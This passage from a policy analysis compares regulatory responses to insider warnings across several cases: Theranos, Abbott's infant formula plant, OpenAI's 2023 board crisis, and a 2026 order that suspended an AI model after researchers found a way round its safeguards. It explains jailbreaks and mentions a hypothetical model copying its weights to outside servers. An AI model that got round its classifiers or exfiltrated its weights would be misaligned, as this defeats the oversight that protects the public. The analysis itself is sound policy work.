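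A later letter from the agency, CMS's *Proposed Sanctions* (2016), reports that the laboratory had no quality-control procedure for the Edison before 15 May 2014, a period that includes most or all of Cheung's time in the clinical laboratory. CMS accepted Theranos's reply that it had run quality checks before that date, but the company couldn't show what rules it had used to decide how many checks to run or which results passed. This fits Cheung's account well, because staff can drop an awkward result without breaking a rule if the laboratory hasn't written down what counts as a pass. For another test on the company's own device, Theranos began testing patients almost 14 months before the laboratory director approved the report showing that the test worked.

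On 25 January 2016 CMS told Theranos that the laboratory posed "immediate jeopardy to patient health and safety". According to the definition KQED quotes, the agency uses that term when a laboratory's failings have caused, are causing or are "likely to cause, at any time," serious harm or death. CMS therefore didn't have to show that a wrong result had already injured a patient.

The jeopardy finding came from hematology (blood counts and clotting tests), not from the vitamin D checks that had worried Cheung. Groden (2016), in *Theranos May Have Run Blood Tests Despite Problems With Quality*, reports that over six months 81 patients received hematology results without adequate quality control. Many of the hematology faults that CMS listed involved ordinary commercial equipment. For example, Theranos had kept no calibration records for its blood-count machines.

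The inspection also left some of the most serious allegations unconfirmed. Theranos pointed out that CMS had not found that the laboratory cheated on proficiency tests, that quality-control data was deleted, or that managers ordered staff to keep testing patients. The company had an obvious interest in stressing this, and an inspection that checks a laboratory against technical rules isn't designed to prove what managers intended. Still, CMS's sanctions don't prove everything that Cheung and Shultz reported.

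### From ten days to six months

CMS gave Theranos ten days from receipt of the January letter to show that it had removed the danger and fixed the other problems. CMS extended the deadline to 12 February at the company's request.

CMS required Theranos to document what it had done for affected patients, how it had looked for others, what it had changed, and how it would check that the changes worked. Theranos's reply cited exhibits that the inspectors couldn't find in the package. Theranos repeatedly concluded that "no patient impact is expected" without explaining how it knew. One log dated a quality check on a bacterial growth medium four days before the laboratory received the medium, and a Theranos reviewer had approved the entry. The inspectors had previously seen a plan that allowed repeat measurements on the company's own device to vary by up to 15 per cent, but the plan in the reply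 allowed 20 per cent.

On 18 March CMS rejected the reply, proposed sanctions and gave Theranos another ten days to object. It imposed the sanctions on 7 July, more than five months after the jeopardy finding:

| Sanction | When it would take effect | Could an appeal delay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on hematology testing | 8 days after the notice | No |
| Fine of $10,000 a day | 5 days after the notice | Collection only |
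| End of Medicare payments for all tests | 60 days after the notice | No |
| Loss of the laboratory's certificate | 60 days after the notice | Yes |

Losing the certificate would also bar Holmes from owning or running a laboratory for at least two years. Fortune (2016) reported that Theranos gave notice in August that it planned to appeal and said it was no longer testing patients at Newark. Theranos later agreed not to own or operate a clinical laboratory for two years, according to an update to The Scientist's *Theranos in Hot Water with CMS*.

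Patients got some protection before any of these sanctions took effect. Walgreens stopped sending samples to Newark soon after the January letter (BioPharma Dive). Theranos withdrew two years of Edison results after CMS's March letter (FDAnews, *CMS Imposes Sanctions on Theranos; Bans CEO from Lab for Two Years*). Kingshuk Das, who became laboratory director that spring, testified that he had voided every Edison test from 2014 and 2015 (Dark Daily). The published finding seems to have put pressure on Theranos and its main partner months before the formal penalties did.

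### How much the letter contributed

A report can lead to an inspection, and the inspection can supply the evidence for an order. In CMS's March letter, for example, all ten factors behind the size of the fine concern failings that the inspectors recorded or the company's failure to correct them. If Theranos had shown that Cheung held a grudge or had misremembered a date, it would still have had to explain the missing calibration records.

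It is harder to say whether the inspection would have gone differently without her. CMS called the visit a "recertification and complaint survey", and a routine inspection was due anyway, almost two years after the last one. According to Dark Daily, inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, had already spent ten days at the Newark site in August and September. The Wall Street Journal published Carreyrou's article in October, while CMS's inspection was still open.

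Cheung's letter probably mattered most for the inspection of the Edison. A routine inspector could reasonably have spent the visit on the commercial machines, which did most of the testing, and might well have found the hematology problems there. An inspector who had read the letter would know to ask for the Edison's quality-control records from 2013 and 2014. Shultz's earlier complaint contained a claim that was just as easy to check, but no inspection followed for about 17 months, so a precise report isn't enough if the agency that receives it doesn't act.

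### Access and standards at an AI developer

CMS could inspect Theranos with or without Cheung's letter, because a laboratory has to accept inspections as a condition of its certificate. The agency could therefore act on her complaint without first deciding whether she was right.

California has no equivalent for AI developers. SB 53 gives officials no right to enter a developer's offices, test its models or read its logs. The Attorney General can issue subpoenas in an investigation, but a company can dispute their scope. The EU's rules are closer to those for laboratories. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model and, if these aren't enough or it suspects serious risks, request access to the model itself. But this power may not cover models that a company uses only internally.

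An AI regulator also has fewer written standards to inspect against. Federal rules specify what a laboratory must check, record and correct, but SB 53 leaves developers to write their own frameworks and doesn't let the state reject a weak one. Self-written standards can still be useful. The 29 per cent failure rate, for example, measured the Edison against Theranos's own limits. But CMS could also challenge those limits. When Theranos accepted variation of up to one and a half times a manufacturer's stated figure, the agency objected that the company had given no reason.

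Laboratory testing also has the advantage of a known right answer, which AI testing mostly lacks. If a sample contains a certain amount of vitamin D and the machine reports twice as much, the machine is wrong. An AI regulator that finds a log of a model completing 14 of 20 simulated break-ins has no official table for judging whether 14 is too many.

CMS's timetable would also be far too slow for some AI emergencies. Its inspectors left Newark in November, but the agency didn't declare immediate jeopardy until January or impose sanctions until July. If an insider reported that a model was copying its own weights to outside servers, the regulator would need to see the access logs within hours, and might have to order the company to disconnect the model while someone reviewed them.

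## Abbott's infant formula plant: a slow response and a costly shutdown

Abbott Laboratories makes Similac and other brands of infant formula. In February 2022 it recalled some of them and stopped production at its plant in Sturgis, Michigan, the largest formula factory in the United States. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had found *Cronobacter sakazakii* there, a bacterium that survives well in dry foods such as milk powder. It is harmless to most people but can kill young babies. The FDA eventually counted four babies who had caught it after drinking the recalled formula, two of whom died.

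A former employee sent a warning about the plant a year before the recall. As with Theranos, the agency already had the power to inspect, so the employee only had to persuade it to use that power.

### Two complaints from one person

The whistleblower had worked in the quality department at Sturgis. Abbott said it had dismissed the employee for serious violations of its food-safety policies. In February 2021 the employee's lawyer complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that handles retaliation claims. According to Taylor (2022), the complaint described failing equipment and formula sold without enough proof that it was safe.

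In October 2021 the lawyer sent the FDA a longer document with similar allegations. It ran to 34 pages, according to the Office of Rosa DeLauro's *DeLauro Shares Whistleblower Report, Contaminated Infant Formula Led to Hospitalizations and Deaths* (2022), a statement from the congresswoman who made it public. A lawyer who specialises in food-poisoning cases summarised the allegations in Bill Marler's *Mr. Abbott, you are going to jail for manufacturing tainted infant formula*. They included these:

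- Staff falsified records, for example by testing the seals on empty cans.
- After finding microorganisms in a batch, the plant removed the part packed at the affected time and released the rest without more tests.
- During an FDA audit in 2019, staff kept the auditors from learning of events connected with microorganisms in formula, and celebrated having done so.
- The plant was lax about cleaning its equipment and about checking the cleaning records.
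- A faulty labelling machine made products hard to trace, so staff could never be certain they had retrieved an affected pallet.

An inspector could check most of this against batch records, cleaning charts and test results. But the same person made both complaints, so they were a single source. That employee had left the plant by February 2021, yet the October document described the lax cleaning as continuing, which only an inspector or someone still working there could verify.

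### 102 days to get inside

OSHA forwarded the first complaint to the FDA on 19 February 2021. The HHS Office of Inspector General reported in *The Food and Drug Administration’s Inspection and Recall Process Should Be Improved* (2024) that an FDA employee had archived it by mistake. The job of coordinating complaints had been vacant for more than a year, and the people covering it had other work. The FDA found the complaint on 7 June 2022, 473 days after receiving it, when a press inquiry prompted a search.

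The FDA missed another chance in September 2021, when inspectors spent five days at Sturgis on a routine visit. On the first day, the agency received a complaint about a 24-day-old baby with a *Cronobacter* infection who had drunk formula from the plant. The staff who handled the complaint didn't know inspectors were at the plant, and the inspectors heard about the baby only after they had finished.

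In October the whistleblower's lawyer sent paper copies of the longer document by courier to seven FDA officials, including the acting commissioner, and emailed it to several others. The agency's leaders never received their copies, probably because the pandemic had left the mailroom short of staff. District staff acknowledged the email and began planning an inspection, but no procedure required them to alert the leadership.

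| Date | Step | Days since 21 October |
|---|---|---|
| 21 October 2021 | District staff acknowledge the complaint | 0 |
| 7 December | FDA asks to interview the whistleblower | 47 |
| 22 December | Interview takes place | 62 |
| 30 December | FDA announces an inspection for 3 January; Abbott reports a COVID-19 outbreak | 70 |
| 31 January 2022 | Inspection begins | 102 |
| 7 February | Swabs give the first sign of *Cronobacter* | 109 |
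| 14 February | FDA's senior leaders receive the complaint | 116 |
| 17 February | Abbott recalls formula and stops production | 119 |
| 16 May | Abbott agrees to a consent decree | 207 |
| 4 June | Production restarts | 226 |

The outbreak accounts for only 28 of the 102 days, the gap between the planned inspection and the actual one. Nearly half of the 102 days had passed before anyone asked to speak to the whistleblower, and the auditors found nothing that prevented the FDA from inspecting the plant first and interviewing the whistleblower later. The recall came 17 days after inspectors entered the plant. Robert Califf, the FDA's commissioner, told Congress in May 2022 that the agency had been "too slow" to interview the whistleblower and to enter the plant.

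During the outbreak, the FDA might have filled the gap by requesting documents. But it noted in an internal review of its response (FDA, 2022) that it had no authority to demand remote access to many food companies' records.

The first complaint also got lost between OSHA and the FDA. OSHA could judge whether Abbott had punished the employee unfairly, but only the FDA could inspect the factory. California's SB 53 carries a similar risk because employees' warnings and developers' incident reports go to different offices, and someone has to notice when both concern the same model.

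### What the inspectors confirmed

The inspection lasted until 18 March and found five strains of *Cronobacter* in the plant, according to Food Safety Magazine. The HHS Office of Inspector General lists four formal findings. Abbott had no adequate system for keeping microorganisms out of the formula throughout production, and it had not properly maintained the surfaces that touched the formula. Its complaint file didn't record whether there was a health hazard, and some workers who handled formula weren't wearing the necessary protective clothing.

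These findings support the whistleblower's general account of poor hygiene. The routine inspection in September 2021 had also found a dirty building and poor handwashing. But none of the four findings in 2022 confirmed the more serious allegations that staff falsified records, released untested formula or deceived auditors.

According to inspection records, FDA inspectors finished their 2019 visit on 24 September. The next day the plant opened a report on a finished batch that had tested positive for *Cronobacter*, and the agency didn't learn of it for two years. This fits the claim that staff hid things from the auditors. But the test result may have arrived that day, and the law didn't require Abbott to report contamination in formula it hadn't distributed.

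Other records favour Abbott. The FDA reviewed three batches that had tested positive and found that Abbott had documented its decisions to reject and destroy them. The paperwork for one batch was incomplete. Of that batch's 22,459 cases, the FDA could produce certificates for 20,736, which had become animal feed. Abbott said a contractor had incinerated the rest and kept no records.

Abbott also questioned the whistleblower's reliability, saying that the allegations had changed and escalated since the dismissal. According to Good Morning America, an Abbott executive testified under oath that the company did not learn of the October document until late April 2022. Neither Abbott nor the FDA mentioned the February 2021 complaint when they testified in May. The FDA had not yet found its copy, but Abbott has less of an excuse because, by Taylor's account, the employee had also alerted the company.

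The reason for the dismissal doesn't change the fact that the FDA's own inspectors collected bacteria. The families' complaints were also independent of the whistleblower. They were evidence that something might be wrong, but not that anyone had falsified a record.

### What the genetic comparison could show

Laboratories used whole genome sequencing, which reads a bacterium's complete DNA, to test whether the plant had made the babies ill. If bacteria from a patient and a factory are a close genetic match, they probably share a source. The laboratories had samples from only two of the four babies. Neither sample matched the strains found at Sturgis, and the two weren't closely related to each other.

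This is good evidence that the strains the inspectors found did not infect those two babies, but it doesn't rule out the plant as the source. No comparison was possible for the other two babies, and inspectors can miss a strain or take swabs after it has gone. The confirmed positive swabs also came from areas that don't touch the formula, so even a match would not have shown how the bacteria got into a can.

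Tests on formula collected after three of the four cases found no *Cronobacter*, but a negative test may be weak evidence that formula is safe. A former FDA official told Congress that the standard test of a production run samples 300 grams from as much as 60,000 pounds of powder and has almost no chance of finding contamination. After the recall, the FDA told its staff not to collect recalled or already opened formula. The HHS Office of Inspector General points out that this instruction could have prevented the FDA from linking a sick baby to a contaminated can.

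The number of cases is weaker evidence than it looks. The FDA counted a baby only if the baby had a confirmed infection and had drunk the recalled formula, so every case was necessarily linked to the Sturgis plant. To learn whether that formula was unusually dangerous, the agency needed to know how many babies fed other brands had caught the same infection, but only two states required such infections to be reported.

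FDA documents differ on how strongly the evidence tied the illnesses to the plant. In March 2022 the agency concluded that the four complaints supported "a case series linked to a common production facility". Two years later it objected to a sentence in the auditors' draft suggesting that a faster response might have prevented the four illnesses. The FDA said the evidence didn't establish a causal link, and the auditors removed the sentence.

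### What the shutdown cost

Abbott had about 40 per cent of the American formula market before the recall, and its Sturgis plant made about 40 per cent of Abbott's American supply, so the plant probably provided roughly 16 per cent of the country's formula.

Burr (2022), a letter from a senator to the FDA's commissioner, gives out-of-stock rates above 40 per cent nationally and as high as 89 per cent in individual states. These rates reflect the whole shortage, which had causes besides the plant's closure. The pandemic had already strained supplies, the recall took existing cans off the shelves, and worried parents presumably bought extra. The rates are therefore an upper limit on the closure's effect, which may have been a good deal smaller.

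Some families could not easily switch brands. According to the Office of Rosa DeLauro, more than 1.2 million babies received formula through WIC, the federal nutrition programme for low-income families, under contracts that limited them to particular brands such as Similac. The Sturgis plant was also a critical producer of special formulas for people with metabolic disorders, some of whom can't safely drink anything else.

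The government had little time to prepare. The FDA discussed its response to the swab results internally on 10 February. It told the Department of Agriculture, which runs WIC, the next day and sent a memo to other agencies on 16 February. Abbott announced the recall on 17 February. The FDA had no power to make manufacturers disclose how much formula they were producing, so it couldn't easily work out who might replace the missing supply. A regulator considering halting a widely used AI model would face the same problem if it didn't know which hospitals or utilities depended on the model.

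### Could a smaller stop have worked?

An inspection in November might have found the same failings before the shortage became a crisis. Abbott could perhaps have repaired the plant in stages, and the government would have had time to arrange imports. Three of the four babies fell ill after district staff acknowledged the October complaint. If the formula did infect them, an earlier recall might have saved lives.

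Later recalls show that a manufacturer can sometimes respond to a *Cronobacter* risk without closing a factory for months. In December 2022 ByHeart recalled five batches of formula, and in February 2023 Reckitt recalled two. Such a limited recall depends on knowing which cans are affected. If products at Sturgis were as hard to trace as the whistleblower alleged, recalling only a few batches might not have been safe.

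It's also far from certain that an earlier visit would have found the bacteria. The inspectors who saw the dirty building in September asked only for voluntary corrections. They might have done the same in November unless someone had shown them the whistleblower's document and told them about the sick baby. An earlier inspection would have helped most if the agency had first combined the information it already had.

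A recall and a short halt seem reasonable on the evidence the FDA had by 17 February, even without a genetic match. It had received reports of three *Cronobacter* infections, one of them fatal, in babies who had drunk formula from Sturgis. It had also confirmed the bacteria inside the plant and had a record of poor hygiene there. The shutdown did definite harm to families to prevent a harm that nobody ever traced to the plant, which is a serious objection, but the decision has to be judged on what officials knew at the time.

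A halt of three and a half months is harder to defend. The FDA never formally ordered one. It presented its results to Abbott and warned the public, and Abbott stopped production itself. Eighty-eight days later, the consent decree, a settlement that a judge can enforce, set the terms for a restart. Before then, according to the FDA's review, its leaders had to weigh contamination against a shortage, which food regulators rarely have to do. The review recommended considering a "decision matrix" for such cases, along with other ways of keeping essential products available.

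Between the consent decree and the end of 2022, the FDA inspected the plant six times, five of them after the restart. One visit, in August, followed new positive and suspected positive tests for *Cronobacter* in finished formula, so the danger of contamination was evidently real. The later visits also suggest that, instead of a long closure, a plant could run under close supervision and hold back each batch until it passes its tests. Whether that would have been safe in March 2022 depends on how quickly Abbott could have repaired the equipment and improved its testing.

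### What the FDA changed

On 9 June 2022, two days after finding the lost complaint, the FDA assigned named officials to monitor the whistleblower inbox and send complaints to the right office. It later trained other staff to cover for the complaints coordinator and began meeting annually with OSHA. The food-safety centre now treats every whistleblower complaint as a priority, and its software automatically notifies senior compliance staff. A separate memorandum specifies which events involving infant formula must be reported to the agency's top leaders, and by whom.

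The agency also created a group of investigators who work only on infant formula and other critical foods, according to 9&10 News' *FDA took months to react to complaint about Abbott infant formula factory* (2024). Congress now requires the FDA to inspect formula plants every year, and manufacturers must report within five business days any interruption likely to disrupt supply.

These changes directly address the mistakes of 2021, but the auditors didn't test whether the new complaint procedures work. Conditions at Sturgis are still disputed. Three years after the recall, ProPublica reported that Abbott employees had raised new concerns about sanitation. Abbott replied in *An Update on Our Sturgis Facility and a Misleading ProPublica Story* that it tests six times as many finished samples for *Cronobacter* as federal rules require.

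By April 2026 the HHS Office of Inspector General had closed eight of its nine recommendations to the FDA. The remaining one is for the FDA to have specific procedures for compelling a formula recall. The agency hadn't used that power in at least 30 years, but would need it if a manufacturer, unlike Abbott, refused to recall its formula voluntarily.

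## OpenAI's board in November 2023: dismissal on evidence from few sources

In November 2023, OpenAI's board of directors dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, immediately and without a hearing, relying partly on what insiders had told it. Five days later it agreed to take him back. The dismissal was close to an emergency order, although the board was not a regulator. The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI and had broad discretion over who ran the company. No statute set out how strong its evidence had to be.

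The directors had easier access to evidence than the agencies in the Theranos and Abbott cases. They could ask OpenAI's executives for documents and interviews themselves, without sending inspectors.

### Sutskever's memo

Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were independent directors. Much of what is known about the dismissal comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Sutskever testified under oath in a deposition in October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*) and again at the trial in May 2026.

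Sutskever had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. It became feasible only after several directors left and most of the rest were no longer "obviously friendly" with Altman. Toner testified, according to Fortune (2026), that the process began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. The directors then talked privately for weeks, according to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's New Yorker investigation, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (2026). One of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots.

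Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo and sent it to the three independent directors in a disappearing email because he worried it would leak. In it, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining executives and setting them against one another. He also accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9* (2026). Sutskever wrote a similar memo about Brockman. He testified that he thought the right response was to dismiss Altman.

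Sutskever said he wanted the memo to paint a picture from "a large number of small pieces of evidence", and Toner likewise spoke of a pattern with "no one single cause". This is a reasonable way to show dishonesty, since a single misleading remark may be a misunderstanding, but it works much better when the pieces come from different people. Several executives who each describe a lie are unlikely all to have misunderstood, but when every example comes from one executive, the directors still have to decide whether that executive is right.

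### How much came from Mira Murati

Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. Several of its claims also depended on her account.

| Claim in the memo | How Sutskever knew | Who else could have confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Altman misled Murati about a colleague's view on the safety review of a new model, GPT-4 Turbo | Murati and her screenshots | Jason Kwon, the colleague |
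| Altman had been pushed out of Y Combinator, a start-up investor he once ran, for similar behaviour | Murati, repeating what Brad Lightcap told her | Lightcap, another OpenAI executive |
| Altman set Daniela Amodei, a former colleague, against Murati | Murati | Amodei |
| Altman subtly retaliated after Murati gave him critical feedback | Murati's screenshots | Diane Yoon, who attended some of their meetings |
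| Altman told Sutskever and a fellow researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run | Partly his own experience | Pachocki |

Sutskever did not speak to Kwon, Lightcap or Yoon about these claims. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why not, he replied, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had fully believed Murati. He thought he had probably shown the finished memo to Murati, who had supplied most of it. He showed it to nobody else at OpenAI before the directors received it, so no other colleague had a chance to correct it.

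The Y Combinator claim had passed from Lightcap to Murati to Sutskever before it reached the directors, who could easily have assumed Sutskever knew it firsthand. Paul Graham, who co-founded Y Combinator, publicly denied in 2024 that it had fired Altman and said it had asked him to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI. A call to Graham in November 2023 might not have settled the matter, but the directors would have learned that someone disputed the claim.

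The claim about GPT-4 Turbo was more serious because it concerned whether the model needed review by the deployment safety board before release. Sutskever testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through that review, or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said, though at the time he thought he did.

Murati later testified under oath that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a model to skip the safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). This appears to be the same episode described in Sutskever's memo. Her testimony is better evidence than the memo because she took part in the conversation and was liable for perjury if she lied about it. But it doesn't corroborate the memo, because she was also the source of the memo's version.

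The screenshots deserve more weight than the stories because a genuine screenshot shows what somebody wrote, whatever Murati remembered or felt about it. But she and Sutskever chose which messages to include, and a later message that explained an apparent lie could easily be missing.

Sutskever's answers about what he checked are probably accurate, even though he had reasons to help OpenAI. He owned a stake worth about $7 billion and believed the company was probably paying his lawyers, and OpenAI benefited if his memo looked flimsy. But he was admitting a weakness in his own work, and Kwon, Lightcap and Yoon could have contradicted him if he had in fact consulted them.

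Sutskever did not conclude that he should have ignored Murati. He said second-hand knowledge can be very useful, but that it is "an invitation for further investigation". The memo suggested people for the directors to interview, including two staff members, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever didn't know whether anyone followed this up, and he remembered no discussion among the directors about speaking to these people. The directors seem to have treated the memo's leads as established findings.

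### What the directors had seen themselves

The directors also had evidence that did not come from Murati. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without telling them (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her evidence alone would be easy to attack, but it agrees with Toner's.

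The directors were first-hand witnesses to whether Altman kept them informed, and needed Sutskever and Murati mainly for what happened among the executives. This makes the case for dismissal stronger than the memo's sourcing suggests, though leaving the board out of a product launch is much less serious than lying to it about a safety review.

According to *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026), Altman mostly answered accusations of dishonesty at the trial by asking for the specific testimony or saying he wasn't aware of the accusations. The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But the suit was about OpenAI's shift towards profit, so the verdict doesn't show whether the memo was accurate.

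### Five days

On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three independent directors voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. They announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company. Murati became interim chief executive.

The announcement did not satisfy the people whose cooperation the board needed. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, testified that he couldn't get clear answers from directors about the specifics (Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*). Murati, the main source of the memo's evidence, had described Altman's behaviour as "creating chaos", but she testified that she wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

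Over the weekend the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, but the idea quickly failed. Microsoft offered jobs to all of OpenAI's employees, and hundreds threatened to leave. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. By Monday he had said publicly that he "deeply regrets" his part and was threatening to quit unless the board resigned, according to Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*. On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman.

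Nobody had refuted the memo in those five days. Sutskever changed sides because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed, and he called his reversal "a Hail Mary". At the trial he still defended his reasons for wanting Altman gone, but he criticised the directors for rushing, for their inexperience and for accepting "legal advice that wasn't very good", as WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports.

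Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their places on the board, and Sutskever left the company in May 2024.

### The WilmerHale review

On 8 December a committee of the new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to find out what had happened. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024:

- A breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman led to the dismissal.
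- The directors' public statement accurately described their decision and their reasons.
- The decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or the company's finances.
- The directors acted quickly, without a full inquiry, without warning important stakeholders and without giving Altman a chance to respond.
- They had the authority to dismiss him, but his conduct "did not mandate removal".

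The new board's chairman, Bret Taylor, told reporters that the review also found the old board had acted in good faith, according to O'Brien and Hadero. Based on the findings, the new board declared its full confidence in Altman and Brockman. It also set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors.

OpenAI had already rehired Altman when it chose what to publish, and it had strong reason to prefer a summary that settled the matter. Some of the findings still favour the directors who dismissed him. According to the summary, Altman's conduct did not oblige the board to remove him, but this does not clear him of dishonesty and leaves open whether a reasonable board might have removed him.

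In an interview that Fortune (2023) quoted, Toner agreed that the dismissal "wasn't about AI safety" and said it was about trust. But trust and safety are hard to separate for a board that supervises an AI developer. If directors can't rely on the chief executive to tell them which models have been through a safety review, they have a safety problem, even if every model so far has been harmless.

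### The case for acting in secret

The directors argue in their defence that several senior people had raised concerns and that warning Altman would have defeated the inquiry. Sutskever testified that he kept the memo from Altman because "he would just find a way to make them disappear", meaning the directors' discussions. Toner gave a similar explanation in a 2024 podcast interview. Altman regained his job within five days, which suggests that the directors were right to expect strong resistance.

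It's less clear how many separate warnings the directors had. Fortune (2025) refers to "several executives" who questioned Altman's suitability and names two, Murati and Sutskever. According to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*, the two had discussed his behaviour with each other "for a long time". They could both be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately.

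Secrecy also made the claims harder to check. Anyone the directors interviewed might have told Altman, so they couldn't have worked through the memo's whole list of names. They could have interviewed one or two people close to the most serious claim, such as Kwon, on the day they acted. Or they could have put Altman on leave, secured the company's messages and hired outside lawyers immediately. A regulator can do much the same with a preservation order and a short, limited halt. WilmerHale's inquiry took three months, which is too long to keep an inquiry secret, but Altman could have been on leave for that time.

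Once the directors had dismissed Altman, they no longer needed to keep the inquiry from him. They now had to persuade employees, Microsoft and Murati herself, but they still gave almost no detail. They may have wanted to protect Murati, who was by then running the company, and their lawyers may have advised silence. But hundreds of people had to decide that weekend whether to follow Altman, and most of them knew only that the board had accused him of lacking candour.

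The dismissal might have failed anyway, because employees had money and friendships at stake and Microsoft had a large investment to protect. But some of the directors' concerns were sound enough for Murati to repeat under oath, and the directors lost with little public argument over whether those concerns were true. An agency that halts a developer's work needs evidence it can show to somebody else, at least to a judge in a closed hearing. If its only evidence is one employee's account and it has promised to keep that employee's identity secret, it may be unable to defend the order even when the account is true.

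### The letter about Q*

Because the board explained so little, other people supplied explanations. On 22 November, the day after the agreement to bring Altman back, Reuters reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the dismissal, warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. Two anonymous people described the letter as one of several grievances behind the dismissal. Reuters had not seen the letter, and the researchers said to have written it did not respond to questions.

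The report linked the letter to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). An anonymous source said that a new model could solve certain mathematical problems when given a great deal of computing power. The model performed only at the level of schoolchildren, but its results made researchers very optimistic about its future. Reuters could not verify the claim.

A person familiar with the matter then told The Verge that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the dismissal. Reuters' source said that Murati had acknowledged the project and the letter in a message to staff. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that she had only told staff about the press reports, without commenting on their accuracy. WilmerHale's findings and Toner's remarks support the denial that a discovery caused the dismissal, but they don't show whether anyone wrote a letter.

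The claim had grown by the time the public heard it. It began with a result on school mathematics, to which researchers added a prediction about where the method might lead. The letter, if the account of it is right, added a warning of danger to humanity, and the people who spoke to Reuters linked it to Altman's dismissal. By 25 November, according to Fortune, Musk was publicly asking what had scared Sutskever "enough to want to fire" Altman. The claim could grow this way without anyone lying, because each person could pass on a sincere interpretation and the next could mistake it for part of the original finding.

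The research turned out to be important. In July 2024 Reuters reported that Q* had become a project called Strawberry, which aimed to improve models' reasoning. According to press reports, the project produced o1, a model OpenAI released that September. Unlike earlier models, o1 works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 83 per cent of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13 per cent for GPT-4o, the company's previous leading model.

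The researchers' optimism was therefore justified. But a regulator deciding whether to halt OpenAI's work in November 2023 would have needed to know what the model could do then, and how soon it might do something dangerous. The only capability described in the Reuters report was school mathematics, and OpenAI released o1 ten months later without a catastrophe. A regulator with the letter could have asked the researchers who wrote it which problems the model had solved and what danger they expected next, but it could not have identified them from the press report alone.

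## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, an AI model that Anthropic had launched three days earlier. Anthropic then switched the model off for everyone. The warning behind the order reportedly came from Amazon, not from an Anthropic employee, so this was not a case of someone reporting their own employer. It is still relevant here because a government acted within about a day on an outside party's claim about a frontier model, and an official who gets an alarming test result from a safety engineer faces much the same decision.

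### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 together, and both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use its models to find and fix software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block apparent requests for help with hacking.

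A jailbreak is a technique for getting a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of forbidden requests, while a narrow one unlocks only a specific behaviour. The difference matters for Fable 5 because its safeguards block access to the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would have given the public a hacking tool that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release.

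### From a phone call to a shutdown

In Fable 5's first days, Amazon researchers testing the model found a way round its safeguards that, by their account, gave users information they could use in a cyberattack. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) draws on interviews with more than half a dozen people to reconstruct what happened next. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day.

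A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reported that President Trump had agreed to the restrictions. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

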